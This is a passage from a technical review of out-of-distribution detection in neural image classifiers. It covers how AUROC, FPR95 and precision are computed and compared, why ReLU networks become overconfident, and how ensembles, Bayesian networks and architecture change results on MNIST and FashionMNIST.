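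*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, shows that raising a model's uncertainty does not necessarily help either. The group trained ensembles in which each network slightly favoured a different class, to make the networks disagree more. Averaged over many network and training-set sizes, mutual information on MNIST test digits rose from 0.014 to 0.245, but AUROC against FashionMNIST was 86.2%, compared with 88.3% for ordinary ensembles.

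Kirsch's pattern has also appeared in larger convolutional networks. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 4 to 41 million parameters on seven classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and used the other three classes as OOD inputs. As the networks grew, both the disagreement between them and their average individual entropy fell. Predictive entropy is the sum of the two, so it also fell, while accuracy and OOD detection improved.

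### Two meanings of FPR95

AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use, while FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. The meaning of FPR95 depends on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs count as "positive", which varies between papers.

| | OOD counts as positive | ID counts as positive |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | flags 95% of OOD images | accepts 95% of ID images |
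| FPR95 | share of ID images flagged | share of OOD images accepted |
| Model A | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% | 50% |

For Model B, flagging 95% of the OOD images requires a threshold below 0.001 nats, which also flags every ID image. Accepting the ID images requires a threshold just above 0.01 nats, which also accepts the half of the OOD images with very low entropy. FPR95 is therefore 100% if OOD is the positive class and 50% if ID is. AUROC is the same either way, provided the score is reversed when the classes are swapped.

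Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, call the two versions FPR95_OOD and FPR95_ID, after the group that counts as positive. They found that papers that cite one another switch between the versions without explanation. Both versions are still in use. *What Information Matters?* (2026), which uses graph data, counts the ID inputs flagged as OOD, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts the OOD inputs accepted as ID. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that some papers do not define the positive group. FPR95 values from those papers cannot safely be compared with values from other papers.

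### How rare OOD inputs change the result

The standard test uses equal numbers of ID and OOD images. In most applications OOD inputs are much rarer, so a larger share of alarms are false. A BNN that Raina and Schmah tested on MNIST→FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.942 and an FPR95 of 21.4%, with OOD as the positive group. The threshold that caught 95% of the clothing images also flagged 21.4% of the digits.

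Suppose a digit reader with these error rates receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are OOD. It catches 95 of the 100 OOD images and flags about 2,119 of the 9,900 digits. Only 95 of its 2,214 alarms are right, or about 4%. The general formula for the share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is

precision = π · c / (π · c + (1 − π) · f)

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD, c is the share of OOD inputs caught and f is the share of ID inputs flagged. With c and f unchanged, precision depends heavily on π:

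| Share of inputs that are OOD | True alarms per 10,000 inputs | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 1,070 | 82% |
| 10% | 950 | 1,926 | 33% |
| 1% | 95 | 2,119 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 2,138 | 0.4% |

AUROC is 0.942 in every row because it does not depend on the proportion of OOD inputs. This makes it convenient for comparing models, but a value of 0.942 does not mean that most alarms are right. When 1% of inputs are OOD, a detector that catches 95% of them would have to flag less than 1% of the digits for half of its alarms to be right.

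Some papers also report AUPR, the area under a curve of precision against the share of OOD inputs caught. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the proportions of ID and OOD inputs. Random scores get an AUPR of about 0.5 on an equal mix and about 0.01 when 1% of inputs are OOD, so a value is hard to interpret without the proportions. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which introduced outlier exposure, used one OOD example for every five ID examples. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, warns that its OOD images often far outnumber its ID images. This raises AUPR when OOD is the positive group, although OOD images would be rare in a clinic. Researchers can correct for this without collecting new data by putting the measured c and f into the precision formula with a realistic π.

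### One threshold, fixed in advance

A deployed system applies one threshold to every input, and its builders have to choose it before they know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive. To compute FPR95 with OOD as the positive group, however, the experimenter sets the threshold using the OOD test images themselves, so a benchmark with five OOD datasets has five thresholds. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that this does not match real use, where nobody can tell the system which dataset the next image comes from.

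They show the effect with ODIN, a detector that adjusts an image and the softmax function before taking the largest probability. They applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and chose one threshold that flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from TinyImageNet, 11.4% from LSUN (scene photographs) and 50.9% from SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.899, which many readers would call good. A threshold chosen for SVHN alone would have made the miss and false alarm rates both 18.5%, but choosing it requires knowing in advance that the out-of-distribution images will be house numbers.

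The simplest sound way to choose a threshold uses only ID data. For a network trained on MNIST, one can set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the entropies of 5,000 validation digits. The system will then flag about 5% of new digits, whatever other inputs it receives, and the experimenter can measure the fraction of clothing images it misses. That fraction is close to FPR95 with ID as the positive group, so this version of FPR95 is the more useful one for planning a real system.

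Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be too high. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a 5% rate produces 495 false alarms, so even if the system catches every OOD image, only about 17% of its alarms are correct. Moving the threshold to the 99.5th percentile cuts the false alarms to about 50, but only 25 validation digits lie above that threshold. With so few digits, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 0.3% or 0.7% instead of the intended 0.5%.

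A threshold is also specific to one trained model. In Kirsch's study, wider ensembles gave lower entropies, so a cutoff chosen for the narrowest ensemble would probably miss more FashionMNIST images if applied to the widest, even though the widest ranked inputs at least as well. Recomputing the percentile after every retraining avoids this.

Another option is to choose the threshold on a separate OOD dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of object, and picked the threshold that made ODIN's two error rates equal. Misses on SVHN fell from 50.9% to 17.0%, but false alarms on CIFAR-10 rose from 5% to 19.6%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

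Using OOD data is riskier when it shapes the score as well as the threshold. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors to the internal features of networks trained on CIFAR-100. A linear detector averaged an AUROC of 94.5% on new images from an OOD dataset used in the fitting, but only 74.7% on one left out. A score that used no OOD data reached 80.8%. The fitted detector had largely learned to recognise particular datasets. Tuning a single constant on a designated validation dataset did not inflate results in this way.

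The threshold can also change after deployment. *ASAT* (2025) describes a system that asks people to label some inputs and uses their labels to update the score and the threshold while keeping false alarms below a set limit. Its guarantee assumes that the kinds of OOD input stay the same over time, so it might not hold if a new kind appears.

### What to report together

Three plots show most of what a single number leaves out. The most informative is a pair of entropy histograms, one for each dataset, on the same axes. A logarithmic entropy axis, or a close-up of the range near zero, keeps the confident predictions from merging into one bar. These histograms would clearly show Model B's low-entropy half. The ROC curve shows whether a middling AUROC comes from moderate overlap everywhere or, as in Model B, from a group of OOD images that no useful threshold can detect. A plot of both error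 rates against the threshold shows how much they change when the threshold moves slightly.

The accompanying numbers should include:

- the mean and median entropy of each dataset as well as the gap, since the gap alone does not show which mean moved
- AUROC, with its spread across training runs
- FPR95 in both versions, each with a plain description such as "share of digits flagged when 95% of clothing is caught"
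- the share of ID images flagged and the share of OOD images missed at one threshold chosen on ID validation data, and kept the same for every OOD dataset
- precision at one or more realistic shares of OOD inputs

Most of these figures come from the test entropies saved for each training run. Setting the threshold also requires the entropies of the ID validation images.

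## Why a classifier can be confident about inputs unlike any it has seen

A network can have near-zero predictive entropy on an out-of-distribution image because its logits keep growing as inputs move away from the training data, or because its features leave out whatever makes the image unfamiliar.

### Logits that grow with distance

Many image classifiers apply the ReLU function, max(0, t), to the output of each internal unit. Each unit then either passes on its value unchanged or outputs zero. For all inputs that activate the same units, the whole network reduces to an affine function,

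f(x) = Vx + a

where x is the list of pixel values, f(x) is the list of logits, V is a matrix and a is a vector. Such a set of inputs is a linear region. A network has finitely many of these regions, each with its own V and a, so its logits are piecewise affine. Along a straight line within a region, every logit changes at a constant rate.

Softmax turns this steady growth into near-certainty. Suppose a two-class network gives an input a logit difference of 2, and the difference grows in proportion to the distance from the all-zero input:

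| Distance | Logit difference | Probability of the favoured class | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.37 |
| ×3 | 6 | 99.75% | 0.017 |
| ×10 | 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.00000004 |

There may be no training data near the two more distant points. The network is confident there only because it extends the same straight line.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction. Suppose that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a scale α > 0 and a class k such that

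softmax_k(f(αx)) ≥ 1 − ε

and the probability of class k tends to 1 as α grows without limit. The proof has three steps.

1. The ray from the origin through x eventually stays in one region. Linear regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must end in one of them.
2. In that last region, the logit of class k at αx is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. Let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over any other class l is α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l), which grows linearly with α.
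3. The softmax probability of class k is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead over l)), summed over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1.

The condition on V rules out two classes whose logits keep a constant difference throughout a region. Hein and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely in a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two logits tie for the fastest growth. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU and leaky ReLU units, and max or average pooling. Batch normalisation in evaluation mode is affine, so it doesn't change the result. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, makes confidence rise more slowly, but it still approaches 1.

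High confidence far from the training data depends on the logits as well as the softmax. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of these points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) found a similar contrast in two-class problems, where fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities on OOD data, while a Gaussian process and another nonparametric Bayesian model gave probabilities around 0.5. All the models were fairly well calibrated on ID data, so checking their calibration there would not have revealed the difference.

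### What averaging several networks changes

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extend the analysis to models that average several ReLU networks, such as deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They increase one input coordinate without limit and keep the others fixed, as if one measurement in a patient's record were extreme. They assume that, for each network, V has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up, so every logit responds to every coordinate. They show that under these conditions four uncertainty measures converge to fixed values: the largest softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, predictive entropy and mutual information.

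The fixed value can be high or low. Suppose each of five networks becomes certain of one class in the limit. The entropy of their average then depends only on how many of them agree:

| Classes favoured by the five networks | Limiting predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Four against one | 0.50 |
| Three against two | 0.67 |
| All different | 1.61 |

Mutual information has the same limits as the ensemble's predictive entropy, because each network's own entropy goes to zero. An ensemble can therefore remain uncertain far from the data, but its uncertainty stops rising with distance. If all five networks agree on a distant input, moving it further away does not help detect that it is unfamiliar.

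Ulmer and Cinà prove that the measures stop responding to small changes in the input. This step also requires that no two logits tie for the highest slope along the scaled coordinate. With a tie, the measures still converge along that line, but changing another coordinate can alter them.

Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the result on a two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking crescents. Single networks, dropout and ordinary ensembles all had large regions of constant certainty far from the data, though these were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its networks to differ. For one classifier, only about 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero entry in V, so the assumption held for most of them. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

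A Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian distribution over its weights behaves somewhat better in the limit. For two classes, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, approximate the probability of the favoured class as

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ is the logistic function, and m and v are the mean and variance of the logit difference across weight samples. As the input moves away, m grows in proportion to α and v in proportion to α², so the fraction tends to a constant. If m = 2α and v = 4α², for instance, the probability tends to 83% instead of 100%, which leaves an entropy of 0.45 nats.

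Confidence that levels off below 100% can still be too high. A follow-up by the same team, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds a random function whose variance grows as α³. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, so the predicted class probabilities become equal in the limit.

### How far these limits are from a clothing image

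These theorems describe inputs that move arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. The theorem shows how a ReLU network can become confident without evidence, but it does not predict the network's predictive entropy on a particular image of a sneaker.

One can roughly check how much further from the origin the unfamiliar images are. An image's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. For a dataset of 784-pixel images, the root-mean-square norm is √(784 · (mean² + standard deviation²)), using the mean and standard deviation of all its pixels. This formula gives:

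| | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.131 | 0.286 |
| Typical norm, raw pixels | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Typical norm, normalised with MNIST constants | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Typical norm, normalised with FashionMNIST constants | 27.4 | 28.0 |

Clothing images are more than twice as bright as digits on average, but their norm is only 1.36 times as large. In the two-class example, moving 1.36 times as far would lower the entropy from 0.37 to 0.23 nats. When a network is trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the unfamiliar images have smaller norms than the familiar ones, so distance from the origin gives no reason to expect extra confidence on them. Yet entropy still separated the datasets poorly in Ren and colleagues' runs of this test. The norm is only a crude guide because coats and digits lie in different directions from the origin, and the theorem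 doesn't say how confident a network is at a given distance in a given direction.

Hein and colleagues measured how far they had to scale images of uniform random noise before a network gave one class 99.9% probability. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Uniform noise of MNIST's size has a norm of about 16, so scaling it by 1.5 gives a norm of about 24, which is nearly twice that of a typical clothing image and close to the 28 of a completely white image. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the MNIST network still labelled 98.7% of the images with more than 95% confidence, so valid images that look nothing like digits can get very confident labels.

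Confidence on clothing can still be much lower. Kristiadi and colleagues tested one MNIST architecture on digits, clothing and noise scaled by a factor of 2,000. They compared an ordinary network with two Bayesian versions, one with a distribution over only the last layer's weights and one over all weights (a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation). The table gives the average of the highest class probability.

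| Test images | Ordinary network | Last layer Bayesian | All layers Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.4% | 92.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.3% | 56.0% | 39.9% |
| Noise × 2,000 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |

The ordinary network was completely confident about the distant noise but far less so about clothing. Making only the last layer Bayesian lowered its confidence on clothing by ten points and barely changed its confidence on the noise. The two-class theorem therefore did not reliably extend to this ten-class network, and behaviour in the limit was a poor guide to behaviour on FashionMNIST.

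### Why confidence often falls instead

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for the lower confidence in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained networks on eight datasets and found that predictions often moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that best prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it has the maximum possible entropy.

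They traced the effect through networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The later layers responded mainly to the few directions in which training images vary. Features of rotated or noisy images lay increasingly outside these directions, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. The output then depended mostly on the network's constant bias terms, which in these networks gave roughly the class frequencies. This corresponds to moving up the table in the two-class example, where reducing the logit difference from 6 to 2 raises the entropy from 0.017 to 0.37 nats.

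This result is compatible with the ReLU theorem because the two involve different changes to the input. Brightening an image without limit eventually makes its logit differences grow, while replacing its content often weakens the features that the network detects. Kang and colleagues studied shifts in which the original labels still apply, such as rotated digits and sketches of familiar objects, so their results do not directly cover images from new classes. They also found exceptions, including images altered to make the network misclassify them, and do not yet know exactly when the pattern holds.

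In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) similarly describe a deep network as a filter for the features of its own classes. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, then showed it 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random patterns. The most confidently labelled patterns were noisy but contained recognisable parts of digits. By this account, clothing images are most likely to get confident labels when they contain strokes or shapes the network associates with a digit.

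### Features that leave out the difference

A classifier needs to keep only the information that separates its own classes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with two input features, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped by noise. The best classifier uses x₁ and ignores x₂.

Suppose the classifier receives x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1,000. The second value is 1,000 standard deviations from anything typical, but the classifier gives the same prediction as for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If noise flips 5% of labels, the correct probability for the favoured class is 95%, and both inputs get an entropy of 0.20 nats. The classifier's confidence does not grow as x₂ moves away from typical values, so it does not depend on extrapolation.

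Whether the classifier should flag an extreme value of x₂ depends on what x₂ measures. An extreme value matters if x₂ is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The classifier cannot learn which case applies from the labels alone, because x₂ is irrelevant to them in both.

In an image network, the layers before the last one turn pixels into a list of features. Feature collapse occurs when these layers give different inputs the same features. If a sneaker gets the same features as a handwritten 7, the two get the same logits and entropy, and no score computed from those features can tell them apart. Pearce and colleagues show a milder case, in which a network trained on some FashionMNIST classes confused ankle boots with digits.

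Training encourages a related effect within each class. Placing all the sevens close together and far from the other digits lowers the loss. Researchers call this tendency neural collapse, and *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links it to feature collapse. A network avoids feature collapse if its feature map h satisfies a lower bound on distances,

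‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ c · ‖x − x′‖ for some c > 0

so that inputs that differ also have different features. Together with a matching upper bound, which keeps h smooth, this is the bi-Lipschitz condition.

The last layer can also discard differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the features preserve. If its weights use only the first of two features, the feature vectors (3, 0) and (3, 100) produce identical logits. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ mainly in directions that the last layer almost ignores, their scores must be similar. The proof covers two scores computed from logits, one of which is the largest softmax probability. The same reasoning applies to entropy, which also depends only on the logits.

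Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each kind of information loss matters. They trained networks on each of five datasets, used the other four as OOD data, and compared entropy with a score that measures how unusual an image's final features are. They attributed this score's improvement over entropy to information that softmax did not use, and its remaining errors to overlapping features.

| Training data | AUROC lost at the softmax | AUROC lost to overlapping features |
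|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| FashionMNIST | 9.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Average of five datasets | 4.2 points | 7.4 points |

Overlapping features were the larger problem on average, but not for networks trained on MNIST or FashionMNIST, whose features usually contained enough information to recognise OOD images. The losses at the softmax come partly from extrapolation and partly from ambiguous ID images, such as shirts that look like coats, which rightly get high entropy and so are hard to separate from OOD images. The split also assumes that the second score models the features accurately, since any error in it counts as overlap.

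### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to train for low confidence on stand-ins for OOD data, as outlier exposure does. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) lists the usual ones: noise, corrupted images, mixtures of classes and images from unrelated datasets. Hein and colleagues used smoothed noise for half of each training batch and penalised the highest class probability on it. In a stronger version, they changed each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel, in whatever way made the network most confident, and trained on the result. For networks trained on MNIST, they report:

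| | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on MNIST test digits | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| Average highest probability, FashionMNIST | 65.4% | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| Average highest probability, handwritten letters | 82.1% | 78.7% | 75.2% |

Training on noise greatly lowered confidence on clothing, although the networks had never seen clothing. It helped much less with letters, which share many strokes with digits. The ReLU theorem still applies to these networks. Training on worst-case noise raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

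Changing the architecture can prevent high confidence on inputs sufficiently far from the training data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines a classifier with a second network that estimates whether an input is in-distribution, and proves that the combined confidence falls for inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose logit uses squared features, so that it eventually outgrows the ordinary logits. With this second method, the probability of the extra class is a better signal than entropy, because when that class takes nearly all the probability, the entropy over all the classes is close to zero even though the input has been detected as foreign. Both guarantees concern distant inputs, so they don't ensure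 low confidence on a sneaker image with pixel values in the normal range.

A distance-based output layer compares an image's features with a typical point for each class and can show that none is close. This avoids softmax's forced choice, but it fails if the sneaker's features have collapsed onto those of a 7. In a two-dimensional test, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that such a model still gave high certainty in places far from its training data, and they fixed this with their sensitivity penalty. They call their explanation for the penalty's success speculative, because the penalty acts only in some directions and collapse should still be possible in others.

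The penalty can also reduce accuracy by making the network respond to changes that don't affect the label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.2% without the penalty to 93.2% with it. The penalty applies in the same way to a medical measurement and the temperature of a distant planet, so researchers have to build in any knowledge of which changes the network should ignore. Van Amersfoort and colleagues did this with convolutional layers, which handle a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image.

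## Why the gap differs between models: training data, averaging and architecture

For models trained on MNIST, with FashionMNIST as the OOD set, the AUROC of softmax entropy can be close to chance or close to perfect. Raina and Schmah got 0.524 from a small convolutional network trained on 500 digits. *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay, 2020) reports an average of 0.979 for small convolutional networks trained on the standard training set. The two experiments differed in the number of training images, but also in the optimiser, the regularisation and the stopping rule. Most published comparisons also differ in several ways at once, so it's often hard to tell why two models get different results.

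### The direction of the test

Abdelzad and colleagues used the same architecture for both directions of the test, with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and dropout. For each direction they trained 35 networks, using seven optimisers and five sets of random starting weights per optimiser. Their averages give more weight to optimisers whose results varied less.

| Softmax entropy | MNIST→FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST→MNIST |
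|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.979 | 0.674 |
| Standard deviation across networks | 0.005 | 0.054 |
| OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted | 8.5% | 76.0% |

Swapping the datasets lowered AUROC by 0.3 and made the result about eleven times as variable. For this architecture, an AUROC of 0.85 would be poor before the swap and excellent after it, so an AUROC for "MNIST and FashionMNIST" means little unless the reader knows which dataset the model was trained on.

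The experiment shows that direction matters, but the swap changes the training images, the difficulty of the classification task and the OOD images at once. Part of the drop probably comes from the high entropy of predictions on ambiguous clothing. That would fit Pearce and colleagues' finding that the softmax step lowered AUROC more for networks trained on FashionMNIST than for those trained on MNIST.

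Abdelzad and colleagues report test accuracies of up to 99.98% on MNIST, or two mistakes in 10,000 digits, and 95.6% to 97.1% on FashionMNIST. Ren and colleagues and van Amersfoort and colleagues reached about 92% on FashionMNIST with similar networks. The figures from Abdelzad and colleagues may be training accuracies. If so, they don't support the paper's premise that the networks were equally good classifiers.

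### The number of training images

Raina and Schmah varied the size of the training set directly, with MNIST as the training data and FashionMNIST as the out-of-distribution data. They drew 500, 1,000 or 5,000 digits, with equal numbers per class, and set aside a fifth of them for validation, so the largest set left 4,000 for training. On each set they trained an ordinary LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network) and a Bayesian version of it. They scored both on 5,000 test digits and 5,000 clothing images.

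| Digits drawn | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, BNN | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, BNN predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.524 | 0.831 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.680 | 0.846 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.793 | 0.942 |

Both models separated the datasets better with more data, and the ordinary network improved more. Raina and Schmah suggest that a small training set leads to overfitting, which makes the network confident even about OOD images. AUROC alone can't confirm this. A network that misclassifies 16% of digits may also have high entropy on many of the digits it classifies correctly, and high entropy on digits lowers AUROC just as low entropy on clothing does. The mean entropy on each dataset would help to distinguish these two explanations, but the paper reports only AUROC and FPR95.

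The networks with less training data also received fewer weight updates. Every ordinary network trained for 200 epochs in batches of 256, which gives about 400 updates with 400 training images and about 3,200 with 4,000. Giving every network the same number of updates, or training each until its validation loss stops improving, would separate the effect of training set size from the effect of training length.

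The results don't include the variation across training runs. The ordinary network's rise from 0.524 to 0.793 is too large to dismiss easily as chance, but the BNN's rise from 0.831 to 0.846 could be chance. The BNN did worse on another measure over the same step. At the threshold that caught 95% of the clothing, it wrongly flagged 51% of digits after training on the smallest set and 58% after training on the middle one.

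### How averaging creates entropy

The BNN's advantage could come from averaging many predictions, which can turn several confident predictions into one uncertain one. Suppose two networks classify an image of a sneaker. One gives 99% to the digit 7 and the other gives 99% to the digit 2, and each spreads its remaining 1% evenly over the other nine digits. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.08 nats. The average of the two predictions gives about 49.6% each to 2 and 7 and has an entropy of 0.76 nats.

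This can change the AUROC because it can change how the images rank by entropy. Suppose the same two networks are given a sloppy 4, and both assign 50% to 4 and 50% to 9. Averaging their predictions leaves the entropy at 0.69 nats.

| Image | Entropy of each network | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Sloppy 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sneaker, networks disagree | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Sneaker, networks agree | 0.08 | 0.08 |

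Either network alone ranks the sneaker as more familiar than the digit. Averaging their predictions reverses this order, but only if the networks disagree about the sneaker. Averaging therefore helps when the networks agree on familiar images but disagree on unfamiliar ones. More disagreement does not guarantee better separation, as Fellaji and colleagues found when they trained networks to favour different classes.

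Better accuracy doesn't fully explain why Raina and Schmah's BNN had a higher AUROC than the ordinary network. The BNN trained on the smallest set was less accurate than the ordinary network trained on the largest (92.6% against 97.0%), but had a higher AUROC (0.831 against 0.793). The two models also differed in more than averaging. The BNN's training pulled its weights towards a prior distribution, which is a form of regularisation. It also used softplus, a smooth alternative to ReLU, whereas the paper describes the ordinary network only as a standard LeNet-5. Scoring the trained BNN once with its mean weights and once with all 500 weight samples would show how much averaging contributes.

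### Evidence from ensembles and dropout

Ensembles offer a more direct comparison, because their members are ordinary networks. Two older studies tested them in the FashionMNIST→MNIST direction.

| Networks averaged | AUROC, Ren and colleagues | AUROC, van Amersfoort and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.746 | 0.843 |
| 5 | 0.839 | 0.861 |
| 10 | 0.851 | not reported |
| 20 | 0.857 | not reported |

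Ren and colleagues gained 0.093 in AUROC from the first five networks and 0.018 from the next fifteen. They do not say whether they scored the averaged prediction by its entropy or by its largest probability. The choice probably matters little, because for a single network the largest probability gave an AUROC (0.734) similar to that of entropy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the entropy of the averaged prediction for their ensemble and gained only 0.018 from five networks.

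Their single network did as well as Ren and colleagues' ensemble of five. They attribute the difference between the two ensembles' results to architecture, but the training differed as well:

| | Ren and colleagues | van Amersfoort and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 2, with 32 and 64 filters | 3, with 64, 128 and 128 filters |
| Described regularisation and normalisation | dropout | weight decay and batch normalisation |
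| Optimiser | Adam | stochastic gradient descent with momentum |
| Epochs | 12 | 30 |
| Accuracy of one network on FashionMNIST | 92.3% | 92.4% |

Any of these choices could have raised AUROC, and nobody tested them one at a time. The networks had nearly identical accuracies on clothing even though their AUROCs differed, so a network's accuracy on clothing is a poor guide to how well its entropy will separate clothing from digits.

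Monte Carlo dropout comes closest to isolating the effect of averaging, because it uses the same trained weights as the ordinary prediction. In Abdelzad and colleagues' experiment, it raised AUROC on FashionMNIST→MNIST from 0.674 to 0.825. On MNIST→FashionMNIST, AUROC was 0.979 to three decimals with and without dropout, which left little room for improvement. The gain on FashionMNIST→MNIST may not come from averaging alone, because switching off random units also changes each individual prediction. The paper also does not specify which score it computed from the dropout passes.

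### Not all Bayesian averages are alike

The exact distribution over a BNN's weights is too complicated to compute, so every BNN uses an approximation, which affects its predictive entropy. One difficulty, explained in *BALI* (Kurle, Klushyn and Herbrich, 2024), is that swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's predictions unchanged. A layer of ten hidden units can be rearranged in 3.6 million ways, so the exact distribution has at least that many equivalent peaks, while a Gaussian, a common approximation, has one.

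According to Kurle and colleagues, training such an approximation favours solutions in which the peaks overlap, such as those where the weights revert to the prior, which is centred on zero. The resulting network often fits the data poorly, especially if it is large. A network whose weights stay close to the prior would probably give uncertain predictions on both digits and clothing, which would raise both mean entropies without necessarily separating them. Kurle and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each layer as a separate linear regression, whose weight distribution has a single peak.

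Raina and Schmah weakened the pull towards the prior by multiplying that term of the loss by 0.1, so their results describe a BNN with this setting. They also suspect that the shape of the prior affects how well mutual information detects OOD images. They used different priors for MNIST and colour photographs, but the networks and pretraining also differed, so this remains a guess.

### Architecture: the circulant-layer experiment

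Margaryan and Hamelryck compared six BNNs on MNIST→FashionMNIST. Each had one hidden layer followed by a tanh function and a linear output layer, and they changed only the type of hidden layer and how they modelled its weights.

A dense layer connects each of the 784 pixels to each of 784 hidden units. A circulant layer makes the same connections, but each row of its weight matrix is the row above shifted by one place, so 784 numbers define the whole matrix. The two-dimensional version, BCCB, slides one image-sized filter across the picture and wraps around at the edges. The "spectral" versions learn the same kinds of filter as frequencies instead of pixel weights. The convolutional layer has eight filters of 3 by 3 pixels.

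The table gives means over three seeds, with standard deviations for AUROC.

| Hidden layer | Accuracy on MNIST | AUROC | Clothing accepted when 95% of digits are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 97.4% | 0.840 ± 0.010 | 50% |
| Spectral circulant | 92.1% | 0.829 ± 0.024 | 64% |
| Spectral BCCB | 91.9% | 0.811 ± 0.025 | 62% |
| Ordinary circulant | 90.3% | 0.781 ± 0.019 | 81% |
| Ordinary BCCB | 89.9% | 0.730 ± 0.035 | 84% |
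| Convolutional | 96.2% | 0.621 ± 0.055 | 72% |

The dense model had the highest accuracy and the highest AUROC of the six models, so these results don't show a consistent trade-off between accuracy and OOD detection. The convolutional model was second in accuracy but had by far the lowest AUROC. The other five models rank in the same order on both measures. The last column ranks the models differently, because the convolutional model accepted fewer clothing images at that threshold than either ordinary circulant-type model.

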